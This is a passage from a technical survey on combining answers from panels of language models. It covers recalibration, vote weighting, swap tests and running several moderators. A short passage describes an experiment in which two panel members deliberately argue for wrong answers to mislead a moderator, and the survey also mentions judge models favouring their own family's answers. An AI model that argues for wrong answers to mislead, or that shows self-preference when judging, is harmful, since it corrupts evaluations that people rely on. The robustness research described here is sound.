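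Many moderators give no numerical confidence score, but a developer can still recalibrate a label such as "verified" by counting how often findings with that label turn out to be real in each domain.

### Corrections fitted in another domain

Labelled cases are often scarcest in the domains where a blind spot is most likely. One option is to fit a correction in domains where they are plentiful and use it elsewhere. Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested this in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* with 13 judges and eight domains, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and Python code. Each judge read one answer at a time and stated the probability that it was correct.

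The main experiment used eight small judges, with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. For each judge, the correction from each of the eight domains was applied to the other seven, which makes $8 \times 8 \times 7 = 448$ transfers. Adding four somewhat larger judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a second set of answers brought the total to 1,176. These are the results for the 448 primary transfers, where "made worse" means a worse Brier score than the judge's raw scores gave.

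| Correction | Average change in Brier score | ECE | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 39.3 | – |
| Platt scaling from one other domain | −0.052 | 37.1 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling from one other domain | −0.147 | 28.1 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other domains together | −0.163 | 27.1 | 17% |
| Platt scaling on 16 labels from the target domain | −0.136 | 25.7 | 12% |
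| Temperature scaling on 16 labels from the target domain | −0.171 | 25.4 | 9% |

Platt scaling fitted elsewhere had a harm rate of 34%, compared with 9% for temperature scaling fitted on local labels, but the two differ in both the scaling method and the source of the labels. Switching to temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement, since that method did harm in only 13% of transfers even without local labels. The remaining four-point difference is well within the margin of error.

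Platt scaling probably transfers badly because $b$ reflects the share of answers that were correct in the original domain. In a fifth of the fits, $a$ was almost zero, so the correction gave nearly the same probability to every answer. If that probability was fitted on an easy domain, it is much too high for a hard one.

The best correction in the table lowered the average Brier score from 0.414 to 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always answering 50%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from moving overconfident judges' probabilities close to 50%. The judges had little ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (their average AUROC was 0.61), and recalibration can't give them that ability.

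Corrections borrowed from another domain posed a greater risk to better judges. The four larger judges started with a Brier score of 0.299, and borrowed Platt scaling worsened the score in 55% of their transfers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0.232. Borrowed Platt scaling worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling on 16 local labels improved it by the same amount and did not worsen it in any domain. These results cover only one strong judge and a small number of questions, but most moderators are more like Claude than like a model with 2 billion parameters.

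### Why similar domains can need different corrections

Afrin and Shihab prove that a developer can't tell whether a correction will transfer between two domains just by checking that about the same share of answers is correct in both. In their counterexample, a judge gives half the answers a score of 0.75 and half a score of 0.25 in every domain.

| | Original domain | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|---|
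| Correct among answers scored 0.75 | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| Correct among answers scored 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% |
| Correct among all answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The accuracy gap is zero for both targets, and their scores look identical. But the original correction, which here leaves the scores unchanged, works perfectly for Target A and fails badly for Target B. A moderator with outdated knowledge of a software library could resemble Target B.

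In the experiment, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the effect of Platt scaling was only 0.25, with an interval that included zero. With the second set of answers, it was 0.09. The judge's raw error on a few labelled cases from the target domain better predicted how well it would do after the correction.

Recalibrating for a new domain requires some labels from that domain. Suppose every answer in the domain gets the same score, and either 25% or 75% of the answers are correct. Without labels, the two cases look the same, so any method must give the same probability in both, and that probability will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points in one of them.

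Afrin and Shihab also devised a formal test that rejects a correction only when it is demonstrably bad. On simulated data, it detected just 13% of the bad corrections even with 1,024 labels from each domain. A developer with 16 labels would do better to use them to fit a temperature.

The study covers only English, with 40 questions per domain and answers from two very small models. None of its judges moderated a panel. The study is good evidence that a correction can fail to transfer, but its harm rates may not apply to a strong moderator that has read several answers.

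### Better probabilities can lead to worse decisions

Many systems act on a confidence score by comparing it with a threshold. Afrin and Shihab had their judges accept an answer if its score was at least 0.5 and abstain otherwise, with a penalty of 0.5 for abstaining. Platt scaling, fitted on the other domains combined, raised the average penalty from 0.507 to 0.728. The correction pushed many scores below the threshold, so the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%.

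This can happen even when the probabilities improve on average, because a decision changes only when its score crosses the threshold. A developer who recalibrates a moderator therefore has to reconsider the threshold too. Moving the threshold along with the scores would reproduce the old decisions exactly.

Recalibration mainly helps a developer set reporting thresholds according to how bad each kind of error is. If missing a real bug is nine times as bad as raising a false alarm, the system should report anything with more than a 10% chance of being real. That rule works badly if the moderator assigns a 10% probability to findings that are real 40% of the time.

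Recalibrating the moderator in each domain would also warn readers where it is unreliable, which its current confidence scores don't do. The moderators Tian and colleagues tested seemed to give roughly 90% confidence regardless of their accuracy. If such a moderator is right half the time in tax law, recalibration would lower its confidence there to about 50%.

### How much each vote should count

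Weighting can change the answer, and for simple questions there is a best way to do it. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and member $i$ of the panel judges it correctly with probability $p_i$ in either case. A "yes" from that member multiplies the odds by $p_i/(1-p_i)$, and a "no" divides them by the same amount. If the members' errors are independent, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add:

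$$\ln\frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} = \sum_i v_i \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

where $v_i$ is 1 for a "yes" and −1 for a "no". The panel should answer "yes" if the sum is positive. Each member's weight is therefore $\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$, its log-odds of being right, a rule that Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. A member that guesses gets a weight of zero, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

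In this example, two members are right 60% of the time, and the first member's accuracy depends on the domain.

| | First member right 90% of the time | First member right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| First member's weight | 2.20 | 0.20 |
| Combined weight of the other two | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy if the panel always follows the first member | 90% | 55% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote | 79% | 62% |

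The first member should overrule the other two in the first domain but not in the second. A developer who learned the weights in the first domain and used them everywhere would gain 11 points there and lose seven in the second, because the weights would extend the first member's blind spot in the second domain to the whole panel.

The first column also shows a limit of weighting. When one member outweighs all the others together, the weighted vote always matches that member's answer. The others can change only the confidence, which is 95% when all three agree and 80% when the first member disagrees with both others.

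### Learning the weights

Weights from a small sample are uncertain, especially for the best members. A model that judges 23 of 25 cases correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy between 75% and 98%, and so a weight between about 1.1 and 3.8. One that judges all 25 correctly would get an infinite weight. Stan and Napoletano (2026) avoid this in *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* by pulling each member's estimated accuracy towards a common value and capping it at 95%.

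Risk analysts have long weighted human experts by their records. In Roger Cooke's method, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers. For each question, they usually give three numbers, which they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. One score measures how well the true values fit those stated chances, and another rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and it drops to zero if the first score is too low.

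Cooke's weights reward experts for judging their own uncertainty accurately and for being informative, whereas a log-odds weight reflects only how often a member is right. Cooke's weights would therefore suit a panel whose members state probabilities or ranges. The seed questions could come from the panel's domain.

Dawid and Skene (1979) devised a way to estimate reliability when nobody has labelled the cases. In a simple form, it works like this:

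1. Take the majority's answers as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each member's error rate against those answers.
3. Work out new probabilities for the answers, with more weight on the members that seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

The method infers each model's reliability from its agreement with the others. This works well if the models' errors are independent and most models are better than chance. But if three of five models make the same mistakes about Polish procurement law, the method will give them high weights and treat the two correct models as unreliable. It is therefore risky in domains where a moderator is likely to need help.

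Results with language models conflict. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) reports that weights estimated without labels added 5.5 points to a panel's accuracy, on top of 8.4 points from using each model's whole distribution of sampled answers instead of a single vote. In Stan and Napoletano's experiment, the label-free method scored 65.9%, while a plain majority vote scored 73.4%. Their three models were similarly accurate, so there was little to gain from weighting. The models had also debated one another first, so some of their agreement may have been imitation.

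Researchers have applied the same idea to judges that compare answers in pairs. *Who can we trust?* reports that a method of this kind consistently beat averaging the judges. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, warn that if a system gives equal weight to judges that differ in reliability, collecting more data can make it more confident in wrong results.

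### Discounting shared errors

The log-odds rule is optimal only if the members err independently, and Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*, point out that language models depend strongly on one another. The size of the problem can be calculated for a small panel, such as one where two members that are each right 60% of the time agree against a third that is right 65% of the time.

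If the pair's errors are independent, their agreement gives odds of $1.5 \times 1.5 = 2.25$ to 1 in favor of their answer. Those odds are higher than the third member's 1.86 to 1, so the panel should choose the pair's answer. If their errors instead have a correlation of 0.391, the average that Kohli found among nine models, they are both right 45.4% of the time and both wrong 25.4% of the time. Their agreement then gives odds of only 1.79 to 1, so the panel should choose the third member's answer.

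A moderator or a program that ignores this correlation will favour the pair's answer. To apply the discount, a developer needs to know how often the two are wrong together, which takes more labelled cases than measuring each one's accuracy. *CARE* (2026) instead estimates the hidden factors that cause several judges to err together, and reports up to 26.8% less error than existing ways of combining judges. A discount can stop a panel from being overconfident, but it can't produce a correct answer that no member gave.

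### Telling the moderator whom to trust

A program can apply these weights only if it can count the answers. It can't do this for research reports or legal opinions, so a developer would have to put the panel members' records in the moderator's prompt, for example by noting that answer B comes from a model that is right 55% of the time in this field. The note shouldn't name the model, since that could encourage self-preference. The moderator can then weigh a member's record against its arguments, but it may not use the record correctly.

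There doesn't seem to be a published test of whether moderators heed such notes, and the closest evidence is discouraging. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave small models four-option questions along with a hint that someone thought a particular option was correct. A hint from a professor moved the models most, but a hint from the user's dog moved them about as much as one from a friend.

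The researchers then told two of the models, one from the Qwen family and one from Gemma, how accurate the source was. If a source is right with probability $r$ and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested option by

$$\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

A source with 90% accuracy should raise the odds of the option it suggests 27-fold. A source with 25% accuracy is no better than chance, so its suggestion should not change the odds, and a source with zero accuracy rules out the option it suggests. Yet both models moved substantially towards the suggested option even when the source's stated accuracy was 25% or zero. They moved away from an option when the prompt said it was *not* the answer, so they could respond to negative evidence when it was stated plainly. Warnings not to trust a quoted source weakened its influence but did not remove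 it.

These models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and stronger ones probably do better. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol combined stated reliabilities almost perfectly. But a panel member also argues for its answer, and a persuasive argument might outweigh a poor record. A developer can check whether the moderator uses the reliability notes by running it twice on the same answers, with two members' notes swapped the second time. If its conclusions hardly ever change on questions where those two members disagree, the notes have little effect on it.

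With an open model, a developer can build the weights into the moderator instead. *BaRe-Mem* (Feng, Huang and Poria, 2026) describes a system that uses earlier verified answers to estimate how likely each of six advisers is to be right on the kind of question being asked. It then reduces the central model's attention to the less reliable advisers' text. The researchers replaced a growing share of the advisers' answers with fluent but wrong ones and measured the accuracy of the central model, Qwen3-14B, on their harder tasks.

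| Misleading answers | 0% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 66.5% | 66.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen with the advisers' answers, no weights | 69.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Qwen with BaRe-Mem | 76.1% | 71.6% | 68.6% |
| Questions on which BaRe-Mem consulted the advisers | 90% | 76% | 21% |

Weighting alone did not achieve this. A version that always consulted the advisers eventually did worse than Qwen alone, because its weights compared the advisers only with each other and didn't measure whether any of them was worth consulting. The full system also estimates the central model's own chance of being right, and ignores the panel when the central model seems more likely to be right. Log-odds weights don't have this particular weakness, because a panel of guessers gets weights of zero and doesn't change the odds.

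A member's accuracy can also be a poor measure of its value to a moderator that reads and combines answers. Zhang and colleagues construct a case in which two members' answers look like random guesses, but the moderator can determine the correct answer by combining them with information that only it has. A log-odds rule would give both members a weight of zero. The case is artificial, but in the paper's experiments the member that helped a moderator most was sometimes weak on its own. To find out what a member contributes, a developer has to run the moderator with and without it.

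### Weighted councils and reasoning graphs

Stan and Napoletano's council had three fairly small models debate whether claims were true. A program then noted only which answers each member proposed, challenged or conceded, and weighted those moves by the member's track record on about 25 labelled cases. The last column of this table shows the accuracy when two of the three members deliberately argued for wrong answers.

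| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy with two hostile members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 73.4% | 16.0 | 36.9% |
| Weighted by record | 75.1% | 1.6 | 73.4% |
| Weighted without labels | 65.9% | 33.8 | 17.8% |
| Moderator that writes a new answer | 71.8% | – | 48.3% |

The moderator in the last row was GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger model than any panel member, but it did slightly worse than counting votes. The hostile members hurt its performance badly because it read their arguments. The weighted rule did not use the arguments and gave those members negative weights, so their support for an answer counted against that answer. This defence works only if a member was already unreliable when the developer collected the labels.

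Without hostile members, weighting helped less than it appears to in the table. When Stan and Napoletano used the same labels to recalibrate the majority vote, its ECE fell to 0.6, below the weighted council's 1.6. The real gain from weighting was 1.7 points of accuracy. Another system, in which one stronger model set out and scored arguments about each claim without consulting the council, reached 78.8%. Although it cost more to run, its result shows that choosing a better model can matter more than weighting several weaker ones.

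*CAREBench*, a test of whether chatbots respond safely to prompts that involve risks to children, uses fitted weights in a panel of judges. Krishna-Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *CAREBench*, have three models score each response from 1 (safe) to 5, and combine the scores as

$$s = 0.70\,s_{\text{Claude Opus 4.6}} + 0.25\,s_{\text{GPT-5.4}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{Gemini 3.1 Pro}}$$

A response fails if $s$ is at least 1.7. The weights and threshold are those that gave the best agreement with human labels. On separate cases, the panel's verdicts agreed with parents' at a kappa of 0.55, about the same as the 0.52 between two parents.

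The formula gives Opus most of the weight. If Opus scores a response 2 and the others score it 1, the total is exactly 1.7 and the response fails. If Opus scores it 1, the response passes unless GPT-5.4 gives it at least a 4, or GPT-5.4 gives it a 3 and Gemini gives it a 5. Gemini's score therefore hardly ever affects the result. The panel works much like Opus judging alone, with a check for strong disagreement, so it has most of Opus's blind spots.

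It might also inherit self-preference. Two Claude models had the lowest failure rates in the test, at 2.3% and 7.0%, while GPT-5.4 failed 58% of the time. But when the panel passed only one of two responses to the same prompt, humans preferred that response 89.3% of the time.

Weights can also apply to steps of reasoning. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) samples 12 chains of reasoning from four models, then uses another model to break them into steps and merge equivalent steps into a graph. A step's weight is the share of chains that contain it, multiplied by the strength of its best-supported set of premises. If 8 of the 12 chains contain a step and its premises have a strength of 0.5, its weight is $\frac{8}{12} \times 0.5 \approx 0.33$. The method selects the answer with the highest weight.

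On one question about American tax law, the chains split six to six. The wrong answer depended on a miscalculation in only two of them, so the graph favoured the right answer. Over seven sets of questions, the method scored 69.4%, compared with 69.0% for a majority vote and 70.3% for Mixture-of-Agents, and it used about four times as much text as the vote. The benefit to readers was clearer. In a study, 18 people found the key steps about as accurately with the method as with a tally of votes, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question instead of 5.1.

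These weights measure popularity rather than reliability, and they penalize minority answers so heavily that an original and correct argument from a lone model would almost certainly lose. A step that appears in one chain out of 12 has a weight of at most 1/12. If the next step appears only in that chain and depends on the first, its weight is at most 1/144.

### When the best member is enough

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) shows how little combining models can achieve when they make the same mistakes. Fortuna and Bertalanič asked 15 open models 529 Fermi problems, whose answers are quantities that one can only estimate. They averaged the answers on a logarithmic scale and measured how many powers of ten separated the result from the truth.

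Mixing five similarly accurate models reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the average of five teams, each made up of repeated answers from one of those models. But the mixture was not clearly better than the team that used only its best member's answers. Across all 4,928 mixtures of two to five models, none was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model alone. A mixture's error depended almost entirely on how accurate its members were (a correlation of 0.98) and hardly at all on how different their errors were.

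The study gave each model a fixed share, so it didn't directly test weights learned from labelled cases. Its data suggest that learned weights might not help much, because the models usually erred in the same direction. They tended to overestimate small quantities and underestimate large ones. If the true answer is 1,000 and three models say 5,000, 8,000 and 20,000, no weighted average of their answers can be lower than 5,000.

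Fortuna and Bertalanič also tried recalibration, by fitting a straight line from the models' estimates to the true answers on a logarithmic scale. This removed the models' overall tendency to guess too high. The error of a team of 30 was then 4.3% lower than that of a single answer, compared with 1.5% lower without recalibration. The errors specific to each question, which made up about nine tenths of the variation, hardly changed, because a formula that depends only on the estimate applies the same correction to any two questions with the same estimate, even when they need opposite corrections.

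All of these models were small or medium-sized and answered with extended reasoning turned off, so stronger models may share fewer mistakes on such questions. The labelled cases used to set a panel's weights will also show whether the panel beats several answers from its best member.

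## Swapping, rotating and multiplying moderators

Recalibration and weighting usually leave the final answer to the same model. If that model can't tell a real bug in Rust code from a false alarm, a developer may do better to replace it, at least for Rust. The developer can test a replacement without rerunning the panel by storing the panel's answers and giving them to another moderator.

| Practice | How it works | What it can repair |
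|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Two moderators read the same stored answers to questions with known results | Nothing directly, but it can reveal a blind spot |
| A fixed moderator for each domain | Each question goes to the moderator that tested best in its domain | A blind spot that another moderator doesn't have |
| Rotation | Moderators take turns, with one for each question | A bias that would otherwise affect every question, but no single answer |
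| Several moderators at once | All of them read the same answers, and something else settles their disagreements | Errors that only some of them make |

### Changing only the moderator

Wang's and Tian's teams each changed the moderator while keeping the panel fixed and found large differences. Later studies suggest the effect depends on the task and on what the moderator is shown.

*YaleNLP @ PerAnsSumm 2025* (Jang, Li and Cohan, 2025) describes a system for online health forums, where a question about gallstones might attract medical facts, advice and personal stories. The system labels the relevant passages in the replies by type, then summarises each type. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B and two of Qwen 2.5 72B supplied the answers, another copy of Llama checked them, and a moderator merged them. The researchers gave the same panel outputs to four moderators. A perfect score in this table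 is 1.

| Arrangement | Labelling passages | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Panel, moderated by Llama 3.3 70B | 0.5063 | 0.3688 |
| Panel, moderated by Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.4719 | 0.3456 |
| Panel, moderated by DeepSeek-R1-Llama 70B | 0.4671 | 0.3411 |
| Panel, moderated by GPT-4o-mini | 0.4027 | 0.2981 |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 0.3968 | 0.2786 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.5697 | 0.4180 |

With GPT-4o-mini as moderator, the panel was barely better at labelling than Llama alone, and worse than Llama with three well-chosen examples in its prompt, which scored 0.4246. So the choice of moderator largely determined whether the panel was worth running. Llama may have had an advantage as moderator because it also wrote half of the panel's answers. GPT-4o alone beat every version of the panel, so a developer who tested only different moderators would have missed the best option.

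As in Wang's experiment, a model's score when it works alone can be a poor guide to how well it will moderate. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Multi-LLM Collaboration System*, compared six moderators for their system, SMCS. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, Qwen3-32B scored 77.8% alone and Llama 3.3 70B scored 69.9%. As moderators they changed places, with Llama about four points ahead. (The paper doesn't specify whether every moderator read identical answers.)

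Tang and colleagues suggest choosing a moderator that follows instructions well, because models that scored higher alone on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, also scored higher as moderators. This is weak support, because the moderator's own text has to obey the instructions on IFEval. A model that follows instructions well would therefore do well as a moderator on this test whether or not it was good at weighing other models' answers.

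Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also gave several moderators the same candidate answers in *LightRouter*, and reported that stronger models merged them better. Their moderators ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to much larger models such as DeepSeek-V3, so the finding doesn't help much in choosing between two strong models.

The gain from a stronger moderator can be small. In one experiment in *Agentic Aggregation*, GLM-4.7-Flash attempted a set of long search and research tasks eight times each, and either GLM itself or the stronger MiniMax-M2.5 moderated the attempts. Scores are averaged over six benchmarks.

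| What the moderator read | GLM as moderator | MiniMax as moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 42.58 | 45.02 |
| Summaries of the attempts | 41.21 | 45.27 |
| Full records, searched as needed | 47.90 | 48.59 |

MiniMax averaged 44.0 in single attempts at these tasks and GLM averaged 30.0, but as moderators they differed by only 0.7 to 4.1 points. With full records, swapping the moderator lost one correct answer out of 150 on one web-browsing test and gained five out of 150 on another search test. Letting GLM read the full records instead of only the final answers added 5.3 points, more than any of the swaps. Using MiniMax for the attempts as well raised the score to 57.31, so most of the remaining improvement would have to come from a better panel.

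The swap was cheap, though. Eight GLM attempts cost about 22 cents per question, and having GLM moderate the full records added half a cent. MiniMax charges three to four times as much per token, so moderation would cost about two cents if it used as many input and output tokens as GLM.

### A swap test on Rust bug reports

The general results can't tell a developer which moderator is better for a particular panel and domain. A swap test can:

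1. Collect cases from the domain with known correct results. For bug reports, include both real bugs and false alarms, or the more lenient moderator will win automatically.
2. Run the panel once and store its answers.
3. Give both moderators the same answers in the same order, with the same instructions.
4. Mark the results without knowing which moderator produced them.
5. Compare the moderators on the cases that only one of them got right.

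Suppose two moderators, A and B, each decide whether 100 reported bugs in Rust programs are real. A is right on 61 and B on 74. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 52 | 9 |
| **A wrong** | 22 | 17 |

The 52 reports that both got right and the 17 that both got wrong don't help to rank them. That leaves 31 reports, of which B got 22 right and A got 9. If the moderators were equally good, each of these would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 22 to 9, in either direction, is

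$$p = \frac{2}{2^{31}} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \binom{31}{k} \approx 0.029$$

This is the exact form of McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results. An approximate 95% interval for B's lead is

$$\frac{22-9}{100} \pm 1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{31 - 13^2/100}}{100} = 0.13 \pm 0.11$$

B's true advantage is plausibly between 2 and 24 percentage points. That is enough evidence to use B for Rust bug reports from this panel, if the two cost about the same. It isn't evidence that B is better at Python or better calibrated. The developer should repeat the test after replacing a panel member or changing the moderator's instructions.

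The result would also be less convincing if it were the most lopsided of many. A developer who compared two equally good moderators in ten domains would have up to a one in four chance of finding at least one result this lopsided. Testing B again on new Rust reports would guard against this.

The 31 reports are worth reading before switching. If A's 22 losses are mostly false alarms that it confirmed, A may just be too lenient, and changing its instructions might be enough. If B's 9 losses are mostly real security holes that it dismissed, B could be the worse choice despite its higher score.

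### A fixed moderator for each domain

Suppose the results are reversed for Python, where A is right 74% of the time and B 61%. On a test with equal numbers of Rust and Python reports, both would average 67.5% and look interchangeable. Sending each report to the better moderator for its language would raise accuracy to 74%. If the sorting program sent 10% of reports to the wrong moderator, accuracy would still be 72.7%.

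There is little direct evidence that assigning moderators by domain works in practice. Tang and colleagues tried it in one experiment, using QwQ-32B for code and Llama for everything else, but they also let all the models write up to four times as much, so we can't tell from the scores what effect each change had.

| Test of code | Llama moderating, shorter limit | Best single model, shorter limit | QwQ moderating, longer limit | Best single model, longer limit |
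|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | 82.8% | 81.8% | 87.0% | 85.2% |
| LiveCodeBench | 52.6% | 44.7% | 65.7% | 64.1% |

Both scores rose, but so did the best single models' scores. The system's lead over the best single model grew by less than a point on MBPP but fell from about eight points to under two on LiveCodeBench. QwQ may still have been the better moderator for code, but these figures don't show that it was.

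The LiveCodeBench result is also a reason not to replace a moderator just because it is weak in a domain. Llama solved only 30.1% of those problems alone, yet with Llama as moderator the system beat every panel member. Llama had some help, because it merged the answers eight times from different subsets and a program picked one of the results. Still, a low solo score calls for a swap test before the moderator is replaced.

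There is better evidence for choosing *panel members* by domain. For each question, SMCS looks up similar questions with known answers and picks the seven models, out of fifteen, that did best on them. Compared with picking seven at random, this raised accuracy on graduate-level science questions from 56.6% to 65.2%, but accuracy on medical questions rose only from 74.3% to 75.8%. A developer could choose moderators the same way, but would need records of how well each model had moderated on similar questions, since the ranking of Qwen and Llama reversed between answering and moderating.

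Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that another option is to skip the panel in some domains. As a baseline for LightRouter, they ran a Mixture-of-Agents panel of five models, with one of the five, DeepSeek-V3, as moderator.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 alone | DeepSeek-V3 moderating the full panel | LightRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 89.3% | 96.2% | 97.2% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 81.2% | 90.7% | 91.6% |
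| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 68.4% | 58.6% | 73.3% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 87.8% | 77.7% | 94.4% |

Reading the panel's answers helped DeepSeek with school mathematics and general knowledge but lowered its score by about ten points in science and programming. LightRouter used the same moderator and did well in both of those subjects. It has DeepSeek rank the opening of each model's answer and continue with only the two most promising models, so weak answers from the rest of the panel were probably part of the problem. The middle column alone therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek has blind spots in science and programming. Before assigning a new moderator to a domain, a developer should try the old one with a smaller panel.

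### Taking turns

With rotation, each question still gets only one moderator, so if that moderator misjudges an answer, no other moderator corrects the mistake. The overall accuracy is the average of the moderators' accuracies. If A and B took turns on the Rust reports, they would be right 67.5% of the time, while B alone would be right 74% of the time. A developer who knows which moderator is better should therefore use only that one.

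Rotation makes more sense when nobody knows which moderator drops the fewest true reports. Suppose that one of three moderators drops 40% of the true bug reports about a certain framework and the other two drop 10%. Rotating evenly among them loses 20%. Choosing one at random and keeping it also loses 20% on average, but with a one in three chance of losing 40%. Rotation removes that risk, but also the chance of losing only 10%.

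Alternating moderators can also help when the same problem comes up repeatedly. If A always drops reports of a certain kind of bug and B always keeps them, a team that uses only A will never see those reports. If A and B alternate, the team will see one by the second review, provided the panel finds the bug again. This usually doesn't help with a single medical diagnosis or legal opinion, because there is no second review.

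Self-preference is similar. If each company's model moderates equally often, no company benefits from being the only one with a moderator that favours its models. Rotation is therefore useful for ranking models over thousands of questions, but the moderator may still favour its own family's answer to any particular question.

The main drawback of rotating moderators is inconsistency. Models differ in strictness, so two nearly identical bug reports could get different decisions on successive days. Each moderator would also need its own recalibration, leaving fewer labelled cases for each.

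Assigning moderators at random at least produces data for comparing them. This is less efficient than a swap test because only one moderator judges each case. With the accuracies in the Rust example, random assignment would need about 290 labelled reports to measure the difference as precisely as the swap test does with 100.

None of the studies described here rotated moderators, so the case for rotation rests on arithmetic like this. A direct test could compare rotation with the best fixed moderator on stored panel answers, both on average and in each domain.

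### Several moderators at once

Running several moderators on every question can correct individual answers if the moderators make different mistakes. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Search for Complex Problem Solving* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four small models that solved problems step by step. At each step, the models proposed answers to a smaller question. One or more of them then moderated by writing merged answers, and a vote over the proposed and merged answers decided the result.

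| Models proposing answers | Models merging them | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|---|
| Four | None (vote only) | 78.98% |
| Four | One | 79.50% |
| Four | Four | 79.97% |
| One | Four | 78.74% |

Using four moderating models instead of one added 0.47 points. On the hardest of the four tests, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the gain was three more correct answers. Using four proposing models instead of one added 1.23 points, so varying the proposers helped more than varying the moderators. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters and moderated intermediate steps rather than final answers, so a system with stronger models could gain more or less.

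A developer with several moderators still needs a way to combine their results. A vote works if the results are simple enough to count. If they aren't, having another model read the moderators' conclusions and decide makes that model the single moderator again.

In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a similar arrangement, in which several judges compared two answers and a "meta-judge" read their verdicts, then picked one or wrote its own. To measure bias, they counted how often the verdict stayed the same after changes that shouldn't affect it, such as reversing the order of the answers, lengthening one answer or claiming that most people preferred one answer.

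Overall, the meta-judges were slightly less consistent than a single judge, usually by no more than 2%. They resisted changes in order better when they read more verdicts. On one dataset, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict when the order was reversed 79.3% of the time alone, 78.6% as a meta-judge with two judges and 85.4% with four. The choice of meta-judge also mattered. With the same four judges, the final verdict stayed the same after the claim about what most people preferred 75% of the time with GPT-4o-mini as meta-judge and 69% with DeepSeek-V3. These figures measure stability, not accuracy.

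Adding a judge designed to ignore the order of the answers barely helped, and the meta-judges didn't favour its verdicts. Better verdicts are of little use if the final model can't distinguish them from worse ones.

Letting moderators argue until they agree may be worse. Ma and colleagues also had a judge debate a critic, and after one round DeepSeek-V3's consistency when the order changed fell from 82% to 72%. Two more rounds didn't restore it. The critic's instructions encouraged it to disagree, which probably contributed to the drop, but developers would still be safer collecting the moderators' conclusions separately and treating disagreement as information.

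### When moderators disagree

The system can use disagreements between moderators to choose which cases to check by some other means. In the Rust example, every decision is either "real" or "false alarm", so the two moderators disagree on exactly the 31 reports that only one of them got right. If a person settles those correctly, accuracy rises from B's 74% to 83%. The remaining 17 errors go undetected because A and B agree on them.

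These checks are not very well targeted. B is wrong on 9 of the 31 disputed reports (29%) and on 17 of the 69 agreed ones (25%), so it is only slightly more likely to be wrong when A disagrees. This is because A is the weaker moderator, and its own errors cause most of the disputes. If A were also right on 74 reports, with the same 17 shared errors, there would be only 18 disputes and B would be wrong in half of them.

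| | A right on 61 | A right on 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed reports | 31 | 18 |
| B's errors among them | 9 | 9 |
| Checking time, at ten minutes each | 5 hours 10 minutes | 3 hours |
| Time per error corrected | 34 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Errors left in agreed reports | 17 | 17 |

Checking reports at random would take about 38 minutes per error, so the weaker version of A saves very little time. A second moderator is best at flagging errors when it is about as accurate as the first and tends to make different mistakes, and a swap test measures both.

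If B is wrong in disputed cases with probability $q$, a mistake wastes $L$ minutes on average, and a reliable check takes $C$ minutes, then checking is worthwhile when $qL > C$. With $q = 0.29$, a ten-minute check is worthwhile if the average mistake wastes more than about 34 minutes. A missed security hole easily wastes that much time, while a misleading code comment may not. A system should also ignore disputes that wouldn't change what anyone does, such as two descriptions of the same bug.

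The kind of check should fit the dispute:

- If the moderators disagree about what a program does, a unit test (a small program that checks one piece of behaviour) can often settle it. It runs in seconds, but someone has to write it, and it must run the code under review with the right library version.
- If they disagree about what a statute, a manual or a patient's record contains, the system should retrieve the document. This costs little when the document is easy to find, but an outdated or irrelevant one can confirm the wrong answer.
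- If they disagree about how serious a bug is, or if tests and documents leave the matter open, a person should decide. This is usually the most expensive check, and the person needs to know the field.

A person who doesn't know the field could make things worse. B is right on 22 of the 31 disputed reports (71%), so anyone less accurate on these would do better to accept B's decision. The person should also see the panel's original answers, because both moderators may have left out the evidence needed to settle the dispute.

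Disputes are harder to detect when moderators write long reports, because a model first has to match the individual claims.

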